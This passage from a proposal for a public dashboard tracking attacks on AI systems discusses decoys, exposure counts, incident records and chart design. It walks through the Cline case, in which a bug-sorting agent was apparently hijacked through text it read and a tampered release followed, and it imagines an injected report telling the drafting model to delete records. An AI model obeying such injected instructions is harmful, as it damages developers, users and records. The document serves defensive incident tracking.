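An AI dashboard should use decoys differently from Shadowserver. Shadowserver's *New Dashboard Extensions* mentions that staff constantly add labels for new kinds of attack. This helps defenders, but it means a total can rise just because the system recognises more attacks. An AI dashboard could run two sets of decoys, one that researchers update freely to discover new attacks and one that they leave unchanged to measure the trend. The unchanged set would slowly go out of date as attackers lost interest in old software, so its replacement would need to run alongside it for several months.

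An AI dashboard should also differ from Shadowserver by keeping all its data and letting anyone download it. Shadowserver shows the public at most two years of data, which isn't enough to check a five-year trend, and its terms forbid scraping.

Shadowserver's decoy data also feeds a public log run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Each entry links a sighting to a CVE identifier and labels it "seen" or "exploited". An AI dashboard could also link its series to CVE identifiers, but it should avoid the word "exploited", which readers could take to mean a break-in at a real company.

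### Choosing an exposure figure

Published figures for the number of AI systems that attackers could reach vary enormously. For Ollama servers, they include:

- 1,139 in September 2025, from a scan by Cisco Talos.
- About 10,600, from Censys, after it removed machines that looked like decoys.
- More than 25,000 in April 2026, from insecurestack (2026), in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, using the same query as Cisco Talos.
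- 175,000, from a joint analysis by Censys and SentinelLABS, as reported in SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*.

If attackers broke into 100 of these servers, the rate would be about one in 11 using the smallest count and one in 1,750 using the largest. Even the same query found 22 times as many servers in April as in September, and insecurestack thinks part of the increase came from the search engine getting better at recognising Ollama. The dashboard's team should run its own scan, keep the recognition rules unchanged, and publish those rules with the result.

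### The minimum record

Each incident would have one short record:

| Field | Content | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent number, with the numbers of the same case in other databases | Public |
| Date of event | Start and end, with their precision, or "unknown" | Public |
| Date of report | When somebody first reported the case, and when editors added it | Public |
| System and version | Product, model and version, or the affected dates for a hosted service | Public after notice to the developer |
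| Kind of attack | A technique from MITRE ATLAS, and whether there was an attacker | Public |
| Access | The tools, files and credentials the AI system could reach | Delayed until the developer has secured them |
| Attack text | The exact prompt, file or code | Withheld from the public, shared with affected developers |
| Evidence grade | Confirmed, strong or suspected | Public |
| Sources | Links to reports, and contact details of private sources | Links public, contact details withheld |
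| CVE links | Identifiers, or "refused", "disputed" or "not requested" | Public |
| Harm | People affected, money lost and disruption, with "unknown" allowed | Public, in ranges if an exact figure would identify the victim |
| Victim | The organisation's name | Withheld unless it is already public |
| Counting notes | Campaign number and method of collection | Public |

Supporters of records designed for AI would want a longer form, which could be an optional attachment. Bieringer and colleagues accept that people may prefer a subset of their 35 fields. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports early complaints that the form was bureaucratic and asked for information that reporters did not have or want to share. The field recording what the AI system can access is still essential, because in cases like Cline's the damage depends on that access.

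The questions about harm need the clearest instructions. When three people filled in the longer form for the same incidents, they disagreed most about how to classify the harm, partly because two of them had much less background in classifying harm than the third. Asking how many people were affected leaves less room for judgement than asking whether a leak was a violation of rights or harm to property.

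The "disputed" option is for cases like Ray's, where people could not agree whether a weakness was a flaw.

A dashboard could also mark incomplete dates as "unknown" or "month only", because filling in the missing details can make the data misleading. *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (Harry, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains how the University of Maryland records cyber events of all kinds. Each record has separate dates for the event and the report, so users can measure the delay between them. But if editors don't know the date of the event, they enter the date of the report, and the case appears to have had no delay. If they know only the month, they enter its first day, so a daily chart would show a false peak at the start of each month.

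The Maryland database also has a useful flag that shows whether each record was collected by its old method or its new one. The new method, introduced in January 2025, uses GDELT, a system that monitors news in more than 60 languages. The flag only splits the records at that date, so it can't show how much of a later rise came from the new method. Measuring that would take a few months of running both methods together.

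ETSI's standard for AI incidents, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), could still be useful for exchanging records. It includes an optional field for the rights to reuse a record, which matters if databases copy records from each other. The dashboard could export records in ETSI's format, with the attack details as additional information.

### One case from report to correction

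The Cline case shows how a record would move through the system. The events are real, but the dashboard's part in them is imagined.

1. Intake. When Adnan Khan went public about Cline's bug-sorting helper on 9 February 2026, editors would have opened a vulnerability record. If Khan had told them in January, they would have kept it private until then. They would have opened an incident record after the intruder published the altered version of Cline on 17 February. A language model could draft both records from the published accounts, and an editor would check them.

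2. Duplicate check. The AI Incident Database has five reports of the case. An editor would compare the product, the date and the altered version, and attach all five to one incident. If the intruder had done the same thing to another company, that would be a second incident with the same campaign number. The AI Incident Database has a related idea called a "variant", which Paeth and colleagues define as an incident with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI systems as a known one.

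3. Evidence grading. Cline itself described the unauthorised release, so the incident would be "confirmed". Michael Bargury's belief that the intruder copied the method from Khan's test project is an inference and would need a separate, lower grade. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar system, in which editors mark each suggested cause of a failure as "known" or "potential".

4. Notice to the developer. Editors would send the draft to Cline and to Anthropic, whose model the helper used. The companies would have five working days to correct facts, but could not veto publication. If users were still in danger, editors would shorten the wait. The notice could also ask which credentials the helper could reach and whether Cline had replaced them all. Cline had deleted the wrong one, so that question might have prevented the incident. (It is, of course, much easier to think of in hindsight.)

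5. Publication. The dashboard would add one vulnerability and one incident to February. The intruder's experiments in January would appear in the incident record but not in the count of attempts, because no fixed sensor saw them. The harm entry would give about 4,000 downloads and leave the number of people affected as "unknown".

6. Correction. Suppose the first version had repeated a headline about 4,000 compromised machines. Once somebody pointed out the mistake, an editor would change "machines" to "downloads", add a dated note, and leave the old version in the archive.

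Outsiders need an easy way to propose corrections. CISA runs a project that adds details to CVE records, and it accepts corrections through a public repository. The researcher who writes as 003random has filed many there. Anyone can see what was wrong and whether CISA fixed it.

Cline had already published its own account, so withholding its name would have protected nobody, though supporters of confidential sharing might object to naming it. If a victim's name was not public, the record would give only the kind of organisation, or less detail if there were so few of that kind that readers could identify the victim.

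### How people misread charts

A correctly drawn chart can still mislead people. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) examined 9,958 Twitter posts containing charts about COVID-19. Only about 12% of the posts had a chart that broke a common design rule, such as one with the bottom of its axis cut off, and these charts were no more common in posts with faulty reasoning than in other posts.

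Among posts that used a chart to argue a point, 84% contained a reasoning error, according to Visualization Design Lab's *How People Actually Lie With Charts* (2023). People picked a convenient period, assumed that one event had caused another, or ignored how the data was collected.

People could easily make several of these mistakes with data on attacks on AI. One person used Sweden's death toll for 2020 to argue that the pandemic was exaggerated, although the figures for that year were incomplete. Another pointed out that Iceland, with its high vaccination rate, had 119 times as many cases as Nigeria, but overlooked that Iceland was doing over 200 times as many tests per person. Similarly, a company that monitors its AI agents closely could look dangerous because it detects more attacks.

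About 55% of the posts contained screenshots of existing charts, mostly from the media, governments and data websites. A warning on a separate page is of little use once someone has copied the chart. In one widely shared example, a US health report carried a warning in its text, but not on the chart, that its data could not show how well vaccines worked.

Every chart on the dashboard should therefore include, inside the image:

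- The rate beside the count, with the exposure figure.
- A 95% interval.
- Paler bars for recent months whose reports are still arriving.
- A line wherever a law, definition or search method changed, with no trend drawn across it.
- The definition of what was counted, and the date of the data.
- One sentence stating the result.

According to *Accessibility Gaps in U.S. Government Dashboards for Blind and Low-Vision Residents* (2025), dashboards on respiratory illness from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention state in words whether hospital admissions are rising, stable or falling, and provide the figures as tables. On an AI dashboard, a fixed statistical rule should determine the words used for a trend, so that nobody can call a small change a "surge".

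The charts should also put each result in context. In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026) tested grey comparison lines in an experiment with 487 people. Participants saw a mediocre country or share with a caption calling it one of the best, then guessed its rank from 0 to 100. Comparison lines reduced the average error by 5.3 points for COVID-19 charts and 3.25 points for share prices, and made participants much more likely to think the chart gave enough context.

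The comparison lines must be chosen by a fixed rule. In the COVID-19 charts, people were less accurate when a language model chose similar countries for the comparison lines than when there were no lines, because the chosen countries were not typical of the world. Participants also trusted charts with comparison lines slightly more, even though the captions were still misleading. On a chart of hijacked agents, the grey lines could show typical, high and low rates across the companies in the panel.

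Automatic publication would prevent some simple mistakes. In May 2020 the US state of Georgia published a chart of COVID-19 cases with the dates out of order, arranged to show descending values. Cases seemed to be falling, but the corrected chart showed they were steady, as *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) recounts. The same tested program should draw the dashboard's charts every month and always put the dates in order.

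*Visualization Design Practices in a Crisis* (2022) found that people who built COVID-19 dashboards tried to prevent misuse by adding definitions and explaining what they counted as a case. Some also left out detailed maps because they thought the maps would frighten people. An AI dashboard should also define its terms, but it should not hide a figure merely because the figure is alarming. Hiding a figure can be justified if publishing it would identify a victim or help an attacker.

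### A panel drawn badly and then properly

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the dashboard has received reports of hijacked AI agents for five quarters. Someone takes the first four and makes this chart:

```
AI AGENT HIJACKINGS QUADRUPLE       (invented numbers)

Quarter 1   ████ 12
Quarter 2   █████ 15
Quarter 3   ██████ 18
Quarter 4   ████████████████ 48
```

The chart's bars and counts are accurate. But a new law requiring reports took effect at the start of Quarter 4, and the chart doesn't show how much work the agents did. It also leaves out Quarter 5, for which 30 reports have arrived so far. Someone who wanted the opposite headline could compare only Quarters 4 and 5 and announce that hijackings had fallen by more than a third.

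The corrected panel adds figures from 40 companies that had reported under the same rules since Quarter 1:

**Hijacked AI agents (invented numbers). No clear change in the rate per task.**

| | All reports | Incidents at the 40 companies | Million agent tasks | Incidents per million tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 (1.0 to 3.7) |
| Quarter 2 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 (1.0 to 3.5) |
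| Quarter 3 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.9) |
| *Reporting law begins* | *Do not compare across this line* | | | |
| Quarter 4 | 48 | 16 | 10 | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| Quarter 5 (incomplete) | 30 so far | 12 so far, about 20 expected | 11 | about 1.8 (0.9 to 3.2) |

The jump in Quarter 4 came almost entirely from companies outside the panel, whose reports rose from 4 to 32. Incidents inside the panel rose only from 14 to 16. The estimated final total for Quarter 5 is about 20 reports, based on the 12 received so far and the assumption that 60% have usually arrived by this stage.

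The intervals are wide, so "no clear change" means the rate could have fallen or risen by more than half between Quarter 1 and Quarter 4. If one attacker had caused several of the incidents, the intervals would need to be even wider. The dashboard should include a note that a panel this small can detect only a large change.

### Who would host it and pay for it

An independent non-profit would be the best host for the dashboard. Companies might hesitate to report to a government agency that could punish them, and a security company would profit if the figures looked frightening. Supporters of compulsory reporting might prefer a regulator, because it can demand information. A reasonable compromise is for regulators to collect the compulsory reports and send the non-profit the parts it may publish.

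Shadowserver shows that this kind of organisation can last. It has operated since 2004 and is registered as a non-profit in the United States and a public-benefit foundation in the Netherlands, according to *Collaborative Response to Emerging Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Exposed Edge Devices* (Kijewski, 2025). The British government paid to develop its dashboard, the EU helped to fund the attack statistics, and organisations in its Alliance help to support the free services.

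This funding doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Shadowserver thanks data partners that include the security companies Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, as well as others that wish to remain anonymous. An AI dashboard would probably need data from similar companies and from AI developers. It could limit their influence with a few rules:

- No single funder provides more than a quarter of the budget.
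- Funders and data suppliers can comment on definitions but can't vote on them.
- Each chart names the suppliers of its data and gives the share from anonymous ones.
- Readers can remove the largest supplier from any trend.
- An outside auditor checks a sample of records every year, including rejected reports.

A quarter is an arbitrary limit, and a new organisation might struggle to find four funders. The organisation should at least keep enough money to operate for a year, since the CVE list nearly stopped in April 2025. The public archive would let another organisation take over if the host closed.

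### False reports and dangerous details

A company could report invented attacks on a competitor, or someone could submit hundreds of plausible cases written by AI. Editors should count an incident only when they have evidence they can check, whether from the victim, the developer, an investigator or a technical record. Reports without such evidence would wait in a private queue. People who submit reports could remain anonymous to the public, and even to the editors if the evidence were good enough without a name.

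The language model that drafts records would also be a target. It would read text from strangers, as Cline's bug-sorting helper did, so an attacker could submit a report containing instructions to delete other reports or mark them as false. The model should have no credentials and no ability to publish or change existing records. An editor would copy its draft into the database.

Attackers could also learn from genuine records, so the public version would describe the kind of attack and a way to reduce the risk, but leave out the working prompt or code. Developers of affected products would get those details immediately. Once a provider had fixed the flaw, editors could release the details to researchers and later to the public. Many prompt injections have no complete fix, so their text might stay restricted for much longer. Some researchers would object that these restrictions make it harder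 to test defences. Letting researchers request access, with a named person responsible for decisions, would partly meet that objection.

The dashboard should never publish the addresses of its decoys, since attackers could then avoid them. It could follow Shadowserver, which publishes country totals without internet addresses and sends detailed warnings privately to those who need them. In November 2026, after an international police operation against criminals who stole login details, Shadowserver announced a special report for notifying victims (*News & Insights*, 2026).

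### What to build first

Two editors and an engineer could publish a modest first version in three months. They could agree on a product list, count its CVE and KEV entries, and put public incidents from 2025 and 2026 into the minimum record. There are still few enough public AI security incidents for two editors to handle. The team could also set up ten decoys, though these would not show a trend for at least a year.

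The most valuable early project would be to repeat Khodayari and colleagues' October 2025 search for hidden instructions on the same share of the October 2024 web archive. This would give the first direct comparison of the two years, but checking thousands of pages by hand could take much of the three months.

This first version would show no trends in incidents or harm, and it should make its limits obvious. MIT's *Incident View* does this well by noting beside its results that a language model classified the incidents and that the underlying database relies on submissions.

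The next stage would need agreements with companies and would probably take a year or more. AI providers could report how many tasks their agents perform, how many pages they read, and how many attacks succeed. About 40 companies that use AI agents could form the fixed panel, and the dashboard's operators would promise to publish only combined figures. MITRE could contribute totals from its confidential incident collection, and insurers could provide a second list of incidents that doesn't depend on the news. If providers refuse to reveal how heavily customers use their products, they could give the figures to an auditor, who would release only the rate of successful attacks.

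The companies most willing to join a voluntary panel may be the most careful ones, which is a good reason not to treat the panel as typical. Supporters of compulsory reporting would probably want to start with a law for the same reason, but lawmakers would learn from a year of voluntary reports which definitions work.

Organizations will probably never report some information unless the law requires it. Lawmakers could add a question about manipulated AI systems to existing data-breach forms and require a public list of large agent hijackings, like the US list of health-data breaches. They could also require regulators in different states and countries to use the same identifier for the same incident, so that it isn't counted more than once. When such a law took effect, the dashboard would mark a break in its totals and continue the panel's figures under the old rules.
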